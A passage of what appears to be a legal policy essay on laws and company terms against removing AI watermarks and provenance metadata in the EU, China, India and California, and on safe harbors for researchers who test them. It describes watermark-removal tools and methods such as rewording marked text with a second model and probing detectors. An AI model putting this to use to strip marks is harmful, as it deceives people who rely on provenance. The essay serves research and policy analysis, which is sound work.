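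The prohibition has exceptions for legitimate purposes, and the code lists security audits and research as examples. Researchers do not have to work at a university, ask permission first or report what they find. This is broader than the COPIED Act, whose only research exception is for large platforms. But the wording is loose: it refers to changes that are "necessary" to keep information accurate or for "specific legitimate processing", and does not explain how a researcher would show that removing watermarks from 1,000 files was necessary.

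Each company also writes its own terms, and could copy the ban but leave out the exceptions. That would depart from the code, but a researcher could not easily enforce the code because they are not a party to it. They could complain to a regulator, or argue in a contract dispute that the exceptions apply anyway.

The contract binds only people who have accepted it. Someone who downloads a Claude-made picture from a news site and removes its credential may have no agreement with Anthropic, even though the code directs companies to prohibit removal by "any other third party". A statute that bans the act of removing a credential would cover that person.

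Because the rule is about metadata, signatories do not have to forbid the removal of watermarks from text, pictures or sound, though they may do so in their own terms. The compulsory ban therefore protects metadata, which a screenshot can strip, but does not cover most published attacks on AI watermarks.

The rule on tools is broader and bars signatories from placing on the market, making available there, promoting or advertising "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". These markings include watermarks and metadata, and the clause contains no explicit exception for research or security audits.

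This resembles the DMCA, under which researchers can get an exemption from the ban on circumvention but not from the bans on circumvention tools. The two differ in who has to obey them.

| | DMCA, section 1201 | EU code, Measure 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not remove or circumvent? | Everyone | Users who have accepted a signatory's terms |
| What does that rule protect? | Access controls on copyrighted works | Metadata marks |
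| Does it have a research exception? | Yes, permanent exceptions and a renewable exemption | Yes, for security audits and research |
| Who may not supply tools? | Everyone | Signatories |
| Does that rule have a research exception? | Only the narrow permissions in sections 1201(g) and (j) | None stated |
| Who can enforce the rules? | Injured parties and prosecutors | Regulators against signatories, and companies against their users |

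A university team can therefore publish a watermark remover without breaching the code, but researchers at a signatory may not be able to. Suppose scientists at Meta, which has signed, find an attack on a rival's image watermark and put a program that performs it on GitHub. The code borrows the AI Act's definitions, under which making something available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Meta could argue that a research release is not commercial. But the words "promote or advertise" have no such limit, and they might apply to a company blog post recommending the program. A cautious lawyer could advise the team to publish the paper without the program.

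The clause does not stop signatories from building removal tools and using them internally, and it does not affect testing firms that have not signed. A testing firm that also sells watermarks and has signed the code would be in a more awkward position, because the attack software it offers clients is a tool for defeating marks.

It is less clear how the clause applies to GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, another signatory, and hosts both academic attack code and programs for removing Claude's watermark. The clause is not limited to tools that a signatory has made, so a strict reader might count hosting them as making them available. Microsoft could reply that it signed as a provider of AI systems, not as a host of other people's software. That reading seems better, because the code's section on marking applies to signatories in their role as providers.

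### What the code does for testing

The same code requires companies to do much of what a removal ban would prevent. Under Measure 3.3, a signatory's marks must survive ordinary handling, as far as that is technically feasible. For text, this includes swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. For pictures, it includes cropping, taking screenshots, and printing and rescanning. A tester who has a second model paraphrase a marked passage is doing something the code classes as typical processing, which it lists separately from malicious attacks.

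Claude's watermark may not survive paraphrasing or translation, as Anthropic accepts, but it could still comply with the code if nothing better is feasible.

Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist malicious behaviour, such as removal or copying. Each company decides which attacks plausibly threaten its products. The code's test is whether the system can detect that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. This test suits forgeries like Nikon's signed fakes better than removal, because a fully removed watermark leaves nothing to detect.

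Companies could complete these assessments without letting outsiders test their watermarks. Measure 3.5 recommends that companies organise or join red-teaming exercises, and suggests public benchmarks and shared datasets. Measure 4.2 requires companies to test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may have independent experts attack the marks, or test under a regulator's supervision. Companies must show regulators their compliance documents on a reasoned request, but neither measure requires them to publish the test results.

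Measure 4.2 requires companies to monitor shortcomings that third parties, including researchers, report with evidence, and to take corrective action. However, it does not protect a researcher whose test broke the company's terms.

Measure 2.1 is more useful because it covers access to detectors. Signatories must always give independent researchers free access, with no limit on the number of requests. They must also give the general public a detector for content that it may see. But they can restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to "verified expert" users with a legitimate need, since its results may be misleading. They must still admit independent researchers, subject to "appropriate access controls and safeguards", and the restriction is supposed to last only until better methods emerge.

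These provisions may not give a researcher permission to attack the mark. The detector's stated purpose is to let people verify whether content came from a particular AI system. A robustness test can involve submitting thousands of slightly altered versions of one passage, as an attacker would to find one that escapes detection. Under the code, companies are supposed to protect their detectors where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and Measure 3.3 recommends rate limits against attacks. A company could cite both to turn a tester away, but the tester could cite the promise of unlimited requests, and the code does not settle which provisions take priority.

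Two of the detector rules would help researchers who gain access to it. The company must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, which should prevent it from collecting a researcher's unpublished attacks. Users can also ask for a digitally signed result containing a fingerprint of the content and the time of the check. A researcher could publish signed results from before and after an attack, so readers would not have to take the figures on trust.

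By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could run a shared detector, which would let researchers compare several companies' marks in one place. Another option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would also help people who write removal tools, because they could see which passages were marked without access to the detector.

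### Claude's watermark and the tools to remove it

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says that the company disclosed the text watermark through an update to its help pages, not a product announcement, and that users cannot turn it off. In a longer explanation published on 14 August, Anthropic said it was applying the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Text that American researchers generate with Claude therefore carries a watermark that exists because of EU law.

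By early December, Anthropic had listed 19 models that watermark their text, including older ones covered by the 2 December deadline. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control how random the word choices are.

Removal tools appeared much sooner than the detector. Stanciuc (2026) relays Business Insider's report on the most popular one, Watermarks Remover, in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris-based entrepreneur, built the first version in about five hours and released it within days of Anthropic's announcement. By 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects that interest them. American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen by 60 per cent in a week.

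Meyer's program strips hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Stripping hidden characters does not affect Claude's text watermark, because Anthropic does not add any such characters. Deleting metadata removes the Content Credentials on files. The text watermark is a pattern in the word choices, which only the rewriting can disturb, and Meyer does not guarantee that it will.

In August he could not have checked it against Claude's own detector, because Anthropic had only promised to offer one "soon". There may not have been any marked text to test it on either. Stanciuc dates the start of marking to 2 August, but Anthropic's article of 14 August still said that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark. The stars show how many people were interested in removing the mark, not whether the program worked.

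Developers could still have tested their programs on the published SynthID-Text method with their own key, as academic teams have done, but they would have needed to count only the passages that the detector flagged before rewriting. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 long passages before rewriting and 15 afterwards. The program has removed the mark from 75 of the 90, or 83 per cent. If the passages are very short, the detector might flag only ten of 100 before rewriting and two afterwards. The program would then have removed only eight marks, but the developer could truthfully advertise that 98 of 100 passages went undetected. The detector would have missed 90 of those before any rewriting because it is weak on short text.

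The detector is now in private preview for eligible organisations and independent researchers. Anthropic also lets selected businesses use it to check their own Claude output. Applicants fill in a form, and Anthropic decides who gets access. An entrepreneur with a popular watermark remover might have trouble qualifying as an independent researcher, and so might a student without a supervisor's support.

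Removal is easier to test on files than on text. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free public tool that looks for a Claude credential without the file leaving the user's device. A tester can strip the credential from a picture and immediately confirm that it is gone. But anyone who uses the tool agrees to Anthropic's usage policy, so even a researcher without a Claude account can be bound by a contract.

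Meyer told Business Insider that he supports content attribution and objects only to this technique, because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". He has a point, since Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A writer whose own essay was watermarked when Claude edited it might want to remove the mark without meaning to deceive anyone.

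Anthropic considers it arguable whether a text is still AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That doubt is reasonable if a person rewrites the text. If another model does, the text is still AI-generated, and under Article 50(2) it should usually carry the second provider's mark instead. Rewriting a text with a model therefore leaves it unwatermarked only if that model does not add a watermark of its own.

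### What Anthropic's terms forbid

Neither Anthropic's *Usage Policy* nor its *Service Specific Terms*, a supplement for business customers, mentions watermarks or Content Credentials. The current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, so Anthropic revised it after the removal tools had appeared. The ban on metadata removal that Measure 1.2 requires could be in the company's other terms or in its documentation, as the code allows. A researcher may have to search several documents to find out what the ban covers and whether it includes the research exception.

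The clause in Anthropic's usage policy that comes closest to a ban on removing watermarks forbids users from bypassing or interfering with "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" without Anthropic's authorisation. A person who rewords a passage on their own computer is not obviously interfering with anything inside a product. The clause would apply more clearly to someone who instructed Claude to write in a way that disrupted the watermark.

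The policy protects some security research, but only from particular sections. The section on breaking into computers and networks allows researchers to test systems they own or have permission to test, and the section on surveillance allows authorised security research. Neither protection covers the section on abuse of Anthropic's platform, which contains the guardrails clause and two others that could affect watermark tests. One forbids banned users from opening a new account, an act that the Register of Copyrights had found not to be circumvention under the DMCA. The other forbids training an AI model on Claude's output without permission, so a researcher would have to ask before training a model on that output to imitate the detector.

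Edwards thought that the ban on bypassing "protective measures" in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which predate the watermark, might apply to removal tools. The context suggests otherwise, because the ban appears in a sentence about disrupting the service, and the other examples there are viruses and floods of traffic. The same terms assign to users whatever rights Anthropic has in Claude's output, and a user who owns a text can normally edit it. Anthropic has said that the watermark does not change users' rights.

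The terms also prohibit reverse engineering the services, except where the law overrides this. The prohibition could affect a researcher who tried to work out the secret key from many samples of marked text. Consumer accounts do not permit automated use either, so anyone generating thousands of samples needs a developer account, which has separate commercial terms.

The usual penalty for a breach is a suspended account, but under the consumer terms, users also agree to cover any losses and reasonable legal fees the breach causes Anthropic. It is unclear whether a court would enforce this clause against a researcher, but a university lawyer would notice it.

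### Telling a removal tool from research code

Watermarks Remover and a scientist's test program can perform the same operation, passing marked text through a second model. An inspector reading only the source code often could not tell them apart.

The code of practice relies on a tool's purpose. If "purpose" means what the program immediately does, the clause covers every robustness test that removes a mark. If it means why the author wrote the program, the answer depends on what the author says. Meyer says his purpose is to object to a technique he thinks is wrong, a scientist would say theirs is measurement, and someone who wanted to sell undetectable essays could copy either statement. Neither reading covers an ordinary chatbot, although asking one to reword a passage may remove the mark just as well.

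How people promote a tool is easier to check, and it is also one of the DMCA's tests. A website that promises to make AI essays pass as a student's own work is advertising deception, while a page that reports how often an attack succeeds, and against which watermark, looks more like research. But a seller can rewrite a page in an afternoon to look like research. A tool's name doesn't help distinguish the two, since "UnMarker" and "Watermarks Remover" are equally open about what the tools do.

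A rule could instead require evidence of testing, such as detection rates before and after removal. Academic code usually comes with such figures, whereas Meyer's program came with no guarantee. But such a rule would favour the programs that remove watermarks most reliably, which are also the most useful to cheats. It would also make a developer's legal position depend on access to the detector, which the company whose watermark is under attack controls.

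Another option is to restrict who receives the code, as the DMCA's exception for encryption research does. This would have little benefit for text watermarks. If one person can build a remover in five hours, taking it off GitHub would delay the next one by about a day. Restriction makes more sense for an attack that takes experts months to develop, but other experts would also lose more if they couldn't get the program.

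A rule could more easily distinguish between publishing a program and running it for customers. A paid website that strips watermarks from whatever people upload has customers, revenue and advertising that a regulator can examine, and scientists seldom need to run one. A rule limited to such services would not apply to UnMarker or Watermarks Remover, or to a student who downloaded Meyer's program to disguise an essay.

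Anthropic's usage policy already covers that student. It forbids misleading audiences about where content came from and submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution. These rules apply whether or not anyone removed a watermark, and they do not require Anthropic to classify the removal program. They are hard to enforce, because without the watermark Anthropic may be unable to show that the essay came from Claude.

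## Removal rules in China, India and California

China, India and California already have binding rules on removing AI marks. China's rules apply to everyone, but the main rule forbids only "malicious" removal. India and California put the duty on companies, so their rules affect researchers mostly through the websites that host their code and test files.

### China's ban on malicious removal

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued labelling measures with three other agencies on 7 March 2025, and they took effect that September. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). AI services must put visible labels on content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. In the questions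 and answers printed with the CAC's Chinese text, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), an official explains that watermarks are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs.

Article 10 forbids organisations and individuals from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the labels the measures provide for. It also forbids supplying tools or services for others to do so maliciously. A watermark that a company adds voluntarily probably counts as one of these labels, because Article 5 describes watermarks as a form of hidden label. A foreign company's watermark may not count if its service isn't subject to Chinese rules.

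The measures don't define "malicious". The official's answer about Article 10 only repeats the article, and neither text mentions research. On a natural reading, the word excludes both accidental removal, such as when an app discards metadata while compressing a photo, and laboratory tests that deceive nobody. But an official could treat any deliberate removal as malicious. The COPIED Act's requirement of an unfair or deceptive practice is easier to apply, because American lawyers can look up how the FTC and the courts have used that phrase.

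An older Chinese rule does not require malice. Article 18 of the deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal AI labels (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). The CAC presents the 2025 measures as adding detail to the earlier rules, and nothing in them repeals Article 18. A researcher who convinced an official that a test was not malicious could therefore still have broken Article 18. The researcher's best defence would be that the deep synthesis rules govern internet services and not private experiments, although Article 18 is addressed to every organisation and individual.

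The penalties are also hard to predict. Article 13 of the 2025 measures sets no fines of its own and leaves enforcement to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities under other laws. A Chinese law journal article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, criticises the measures for lacking rules on remedies and suggests adding exceptions as the technology develops.

### Sellers, tutorials and a newspaper's test

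On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included tutorials on removing AI labels and the supply of removal tools, according to an investigation in *Southern Metropolis Daily* (Yin, 2026, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*). By late June the authorities had taken action against some tutorial writers and tool sellers. Yin doesn't report how many, or what penalties they received.

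Most of the tools in the investigation cost between one and ten yuan on second-hand marketplaces, where sellers promised that the tools would get AI pictures past a platform's checks. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that these sellers directly violate Article 10. Some sellers describe the tools as ordinary photo editors, but Chen thought that selling points such as "anti-detection" show malice. In serious cases, sellers who know that customers use a tool to commit fraud or forge evidence could also be guilty of a crime.

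Chen's approach should help academics, who normally report an attack's success rate and don't promise customers that it will work. The attention to tutorials in the campaign is more worrying for them. Article 10 mentions tools and services but not instructions, and some of the tutorials Yin describes came from enthusiasts who shared open-source programs for free. A detailed paper or recorded lecture could look much like those tutorials. Verance's lawyer made a similar argument about Felten's paper.

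The newspaper's reporters also ran their own test. They generated pictures of handmade jewellery, treated them with removal tools and posted them under an invented brand name. The platforms labelled the original pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes but did not label the treated ones. Several real users followed the account, and one asked how to buy the earrings. The newspaper openly described this adversarial test of the platforms' detection, even though it had misled members of the public, so some testing is evidently possible in China. But an established newspaper whose article supports a government campaign has less to fear than a student whose paper embarrasses a large company.

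Chinese authorities publish large enforcement figures, but few of them concern label removal. In February 2026 they penalised 13,421 accounts and took down more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li called this the first major action disclosed under the labelling rules in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). In April regulators punished three platforms for labelling failures (Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

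The campaign that began on 30 April covered much more than labels. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and took down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). The regulator did not say how many of the goods were removal tools or what was wrong with the datasets. The first phase also targeted data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in AI training data, which seems a likelier reason for removing the datasets than watermark research. In the second phase, the authorities acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, but the summary in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) concentrates on false information, impersonation and harm to minors.

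None of these reports mentions action against a researcher. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reports identify few of the people penalised, and researchers may have avoided the subject. A fall in the number of watermark attacks published by Chinese universities after September 2025 would also be hard to interpret, because the broader 2023 ban may already have discouraged some of the work.

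### India's rule for intermediaries

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). An intermediary is anyone who handles information on behalf of another person, for example by receiving, storing or sending it (Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*).

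The removal rule applies to intermediaries that let users create or alter AI content. According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026), they must label the content clearly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or other provenance data that identifies the service. They must also prevent users from removing, editing or hiding these marks.

The rule doesn't bind users. A researcher who downloads a clip and uses a laptop to remove its mark is not handling information for anyone else, and so is not an intermediary. If an AI service gave its customers a button for deleting the mark, only the service would break the rule. A service can still suspend customers for breaking its own terms, and the amendments require it to remind users at least once every three months that it can do so.

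A researcher could become an intermediary by turning a removal program into a public website that alters pictures visitors upload and sends them back. Scientists sometimes publish such demonstrations so that readers can try a method without installing anything. Releasing only the code would be safer in India.

The rule also leaves out text, because its definition of synthetic content covers only audio, images and video that depict a person or event realistically enough to be mistaken for the real thing. It therefore doesn't cover Claude's text watermark or a mark on an obvious cartoon.

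The definition also excludes the routine, good-faith preparation of documents, slides and "research outputs", provided that nobody creates a false document in the process. A scientist could probably rely on this exclusion to print an illustrative AI picture in a paper without a label. But it is not a research exception to the removal rule, and it would not help an AI service that let scientists remove the marks from realistic videos.

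Researchers are more likely to face problems on social media. Large platforms must ask users whether their posts are synthetic and take reasonable technical steps to check the answer. Anyone who repeated the Chinese newspaper's test in India would have to give a false answer, and the platform could close their account. It would have a strong reason to do so, because a platform that fails in its duties can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

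### California's rules for licensees, platforms and hosts

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the pictures, video and sound their systems generate, and to offer a free detector. Like India's rules, it does not require marks in text.

The act's rule for licensees protects a system's ability to mark content, not the marks on individual files. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. If the licensee keeps using it, state and local lawyers can seek an injunction and their legal costs, according to the amended text in AGORA's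 *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

A licensee may therefore remove the mark from a finished picture without breaking this rule, but may not switch off marking in the system. That could prevent some useful experiments, because a laboratory could lose its licence for running a comparison like Lasso Security's, with and without the watermark, on a licensed image generator.

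AB 853, which became law in October 2025, added a rule for social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures from content, as far as compliance is technically feasible. AB 2713, which became law on 30 September 2026, rewrote this rule. According to CalMatters (2026), the ban now also covers content that users download. For example, a platform could no longer show a photograph's Content Credentials on its website but remove them from the downloaded copy.

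AB 2713 also clarifies that platforms need not act on provenance data that doesn't fit widely adopted standards. Content Credentials fit such a standard, but a watermark that only its owner can read may not. The ban has no research exception, even for a platform's own engineers. They could avoid the ban by testing marks on pictures they generated themselves, since it covers only content that people upload to, view on or download from the platform.

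AB 853's rule for websites that offer AI models for download is the closest thing California has to a ban on removal tools. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures the act requires. The rule is clearly aimed at image generators that don't mark their pictures, but some attacks remove a watermark by having a generative model redraw the picture without a disclosure. If a program that does this counts as a generative AI system, GitHub might have to take it down.

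The act probably does not require a research program to place disclosures, because that duty applies only to providers with more than a million users. But the act does not settle this point, and a hosting site could find it easier to remove the program than to argue.

Each violation generally carries a $5,000 penalty. For AI providers and large platforms, every day counts as a new violation, so a platform that stripped credentials for 30 days could owe $150,000. Only California's attorney general and city and county lawyers can sue under the act, so a company in Verance's position could not use it to threaten a researcher.

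### California's failed tool ban

California nearly adopted a much broader rule in AB 3211, which Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member behind AB 853, introduced in February 2024. The 10 June 2024 version, in the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), would have barred providers and distributors of software and online services from making available any tool "designed to remove watermarks from synthetic content".

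The clause had no research exception and did not require intent to deceive. UnMarker is designed to remove watermarks, and a scientist who posts it on GitHub is distributing it, so both the scientist and GitHub could have broken the law. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5 per cent of the violator's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. A university with annual revenue of $2 billion could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million.

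The same bill would have required an AI company to pay outside experts to test whether people could easily remove its watermarks or add them to genuine content. The tests would have taken place before the company released a new system and every year afterwards. The company would have had to publish a summary, without details that would help anyone defeat the marks, and send the full report to the state's technology department. It would also have had to report serious flaws within 96 hours and try to notify the people affected, including researchers who had received wrong results from its detector.

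These duties would have produced more testing, but under the companies' control. An expert hired by a company could have written and used a removal program. Another laboratory could not have supplied one, and the expert could not have released the program afterwards for others to check the result. The Assembly passed the bill, and legislators amended it again after June, but it stalled in the Senate on 31 August 2024. The enacted version of Wicks's later bill, AB 853, kept duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers but contained no general ban on removal tools.

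### One research project under four rules

Suppose a university team generates 1,000 pictures with a commercial AI service, removes the watermarks on its own computers, and publishes the removal program and its success rate on GitHub.

| | China | India | California | AB 3211 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | Everyone | Intermediaries that let users create or alter AI content | Licensees, large platforms and model-hosting sites | Suppliers of software and online services |
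| Does purpose matter? | Yes under the 2025 measures, no under the 2023 rule | No | No | Only the purpose the tool was designed for |
| Tool ban | Yes, for tools supplied for malicious removal | No, but a public removal website could be covered | No, except perhaps for some generative models | Yes |
| Research exception | None | None | None | None |
| Who enforces? | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Courts, if an intermediary loses its immunity | State, city and county lawyers | The state technology department |
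| May the team run the experiment? | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it publish the code? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if GitHub will host it | No |

The team doesn't need a research exception in India or California, because the removal rules there don't apply to it. It would still have to follow the AI service's terms of use. In China, it would have to show that it did not supply the program for others to use maliciously, which is difficult when anyone can download the program. A cautious university lawyer in Beijing might advise the team to publish the success rate and share the code only with other laboratories.

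The team could reduce its risk in China by choosing a watermark from a service that the Chinese rules do not cover. Switching from pictures to text would not help, because the rules also cover text.

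## What a safe harbor would have to cover

A safe harbor is a promise, in law or from a company, that people who meet certain conditions will not face liability or lose access to a service. People who test AI watermarks need an unusually broad one because a single experiment can raise questions under bans on watermark removal, bans on removal tools, copyright law, computer crime law and the terms of several AI companies. A researcher protected from all but one of these can still receive a threatening letter.

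### Three existing models

The most detailed proposal for AI is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), which asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Shayne Longpre of MIT spoke at the Copyright Office's hearing a month later. His co-authors included Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney had banned.

Under the first commitment, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who studied its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. It would not bring DMCA claims, would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and would waive any conflicting terms of use. Under the second, a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore those it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have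 to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid disrupting systems or using other people's data.

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under that law, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going against its advice. Under the policy, merely breaking a website's terms, for example by using a pseudonym, does not justify a federal charge.

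The newest model comes from HackerOne, which runs programs that companies use to receive reports of flaws. In January 2026 it published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections on its AI systems.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Department of Justice | HackerOne |
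|---|---|---|---|
| What may people test? | Any flaw in the company's AI systems | Security flaws | Flaws and unintended results in the company's AI systems |
| May they share test programs? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| May they publish findings? | Yes, usually after 90 days | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Who qualifies? | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone acting in good faith | Anyone acting in good faith |
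| Must they ask first? | Not for legal protection | No | No, but they should ask about doubtful cases |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Federal prosecutors | The company and the researcher together |
| Does it stop private lawsuits? | Only the company's own | No | Only the company's own |
| Does it waive terms of use? | Yes | No, but a breach alone does not justify a charge | Yes, to a limited extent |
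| Does it protect accounts? | Yes | No | Not expressly |

### The acts a test requires

An exception has to cover the acts that the ban forbids. The Justice Department's policy covers "accessing a computer solely for purposes of good-faith testing", which suits the CFAA because that law punishes people for accessing computers without authorisation. Under a removal ban, a student who reworded a watermarked passage would commit an offence even on a laptop they were allowed to use, and an exception for accessing a computer might not excuse the rewording.

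Legislators could easily make this mistake, because the department's definition has become a common starting point. IBM (2025) uses almost the same words in its safe harbor. A watermark exception should instead explicitly cover removing, altering and forging marks, and probing detectors. It should include forgery because a tester needs to know whether someone could put a valid mark on a fake, as Horshack did with Nikon's camera.

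The exception also has to cover research that is not usually considered security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that existing protections may not cover tests for problems such as inaccuracy or discrimination, because these are not necessarily "security" or "safety" work. Tests of whether a watermark survives rewording could be unprotected for the same reason. HackerOne's AI definition is a better fit because it covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and its customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists robustness issues.

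A safe harbor for robustness tests would also have to allow as many removals as a reliable measurement requires. In its disclosure policy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful removal proves that a watermark is removable, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. If a tester removes the mark from nine passages out of ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. With 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88 and 92 per cent.

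A safe harbor can reasonably have limits. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that merely possessing evidence of some flaws, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, may be a crime. A watermark exception need not change that, because a tester can measure the same watermark on other images.

### Programs and publication

None of the three models expressly protects people who build or share test programs. The DMCA's security exemption leaves the same gap, but it matters more for watermarks because a test that removes 1,000 of them has to be automated. If an exception covered only the removals, researchers could run the experiment but might not be able to share the program that others would need to check it.

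Legislators could allow sharing only with collaborators and people checking the results, as section 1201(g) of the DMCA does for encryption research. But it is hard to know in advance who will want to check a result or, as happened with UnMarker, design a defence against the attack. Without clear rules, researchers may share too little. Longpre and colleagues describe AI testers who show their most sensitive findings only to a few close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce.

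A waiting period is a milder restriction. Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to notify the company before they publish a vulnerability, though the company says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Waiting makes sense when the company can use the time to fix something, as Nikon could have done.

The same wait helps much less against an attack that rewords text. The company may have no better watermark to switch to, and text it has already generated will keep the old one. OpenAI (2026) draws a similar distinction in its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays people to report certain problems. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A rewording attack might not qualify, because there may be no such steps.

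A duty to notify also has to specify whom the researcher should tell. An attack on SynthID-Text, for example, could concern both Google and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that companies rarely pass reports on to others, and that researchers often have to fill in several forms about one flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. A fairer rule would require notice only to the company whose product the researcher tested.

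People who join OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, a program for testing safeguards against biological misuse, must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Permanent secrecy may be justified when the details could help someone make a weapon, but requiring it of watermark researchers would impose the same condition that led Felten's team to turn down the music industry's prize.

### Credentials, permission and good faith

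OpenAI also asks applicants for its biological program to give their affiliation and experience. A legal safe harbor should not depend on either. Longpre and colleagues would protect people based on their conduct rather than their identity. The Nikon flaw shows why, since people could check whether the camera would sign a fake without knowing Horshack's real name or employer.

Credentials can still be useful evidence that someone was doing research. A judge may reasonably find this easier to believe about a watermark researcher with ten published papers. But if the law required credentials for protection, a hobbyist who ran a careful test would have less protection than a professor who ran a careless one.

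Requiring permission would exclude even more people. Most companies in the 2017 permission experiment never agreed to a test, and a company that knows its watermark is weak would have a good reason not to reply.

Whoever decides what counts as good faith can weaken all these protections. Longpre and colleagues found that the safe harbors Meta and Anthropic offered in early 2024 gave the companies "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher under such a policy would not learn whether it protected them until after they had published something the company disliked.

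HackerOne's guide to its safe harbors rejects this approach, saying that a company should not decide the question alone or withdraw protection retroactively over a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to "best practices and standards". This is an improvement, but it gives nobody the final say, whereas a statute can leave the decision to a court.

A safe harbor would also need a careful definition of good faith. The Justice Department's definition requires a person to access the computer "solely" for testing, but most people have other reasons for their work too, such as earning a degree or getting paid. HackerOne's definition for AI omits "solely" but still requires people to use the findings "primarily" for security or safety.

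IBM's definition also requires research to be designed to avoid harm to IBM, as well as to individuals and the public. The company probably meant damage to systems, but an accurate report that its product is weak could also harm it by driving away customers. A watermark law should state that embarrassment and lost sales from accurate findings do not count as harm.

### Private lawsuits and terms of use

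The Justice Department's policy would not have helped Felten or Halderman, because private companies threatened them under the DMCA. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) points out that the policy also does not protect researchers from civil suits under the CFAA or from state anti-hacking laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* makes the same point about civil liability. The policy's coverage of AI is also unclear, and HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

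Companies can protect researchers from private lawsuits by promising not to sue, but each promise binds only the company that makes it. Suppose a student generates text with Claude, rewords it with another company's model and posts the results on a social network. Anthropic's promise would not stop the other two companies from enforcing their terms. If the text came from a novel that Claude had translated, the novelist could sue too. HackerOne's statement includes this limit, and its only remedy is that the company making the promise will, if asked, make it known that the research was in good faith.

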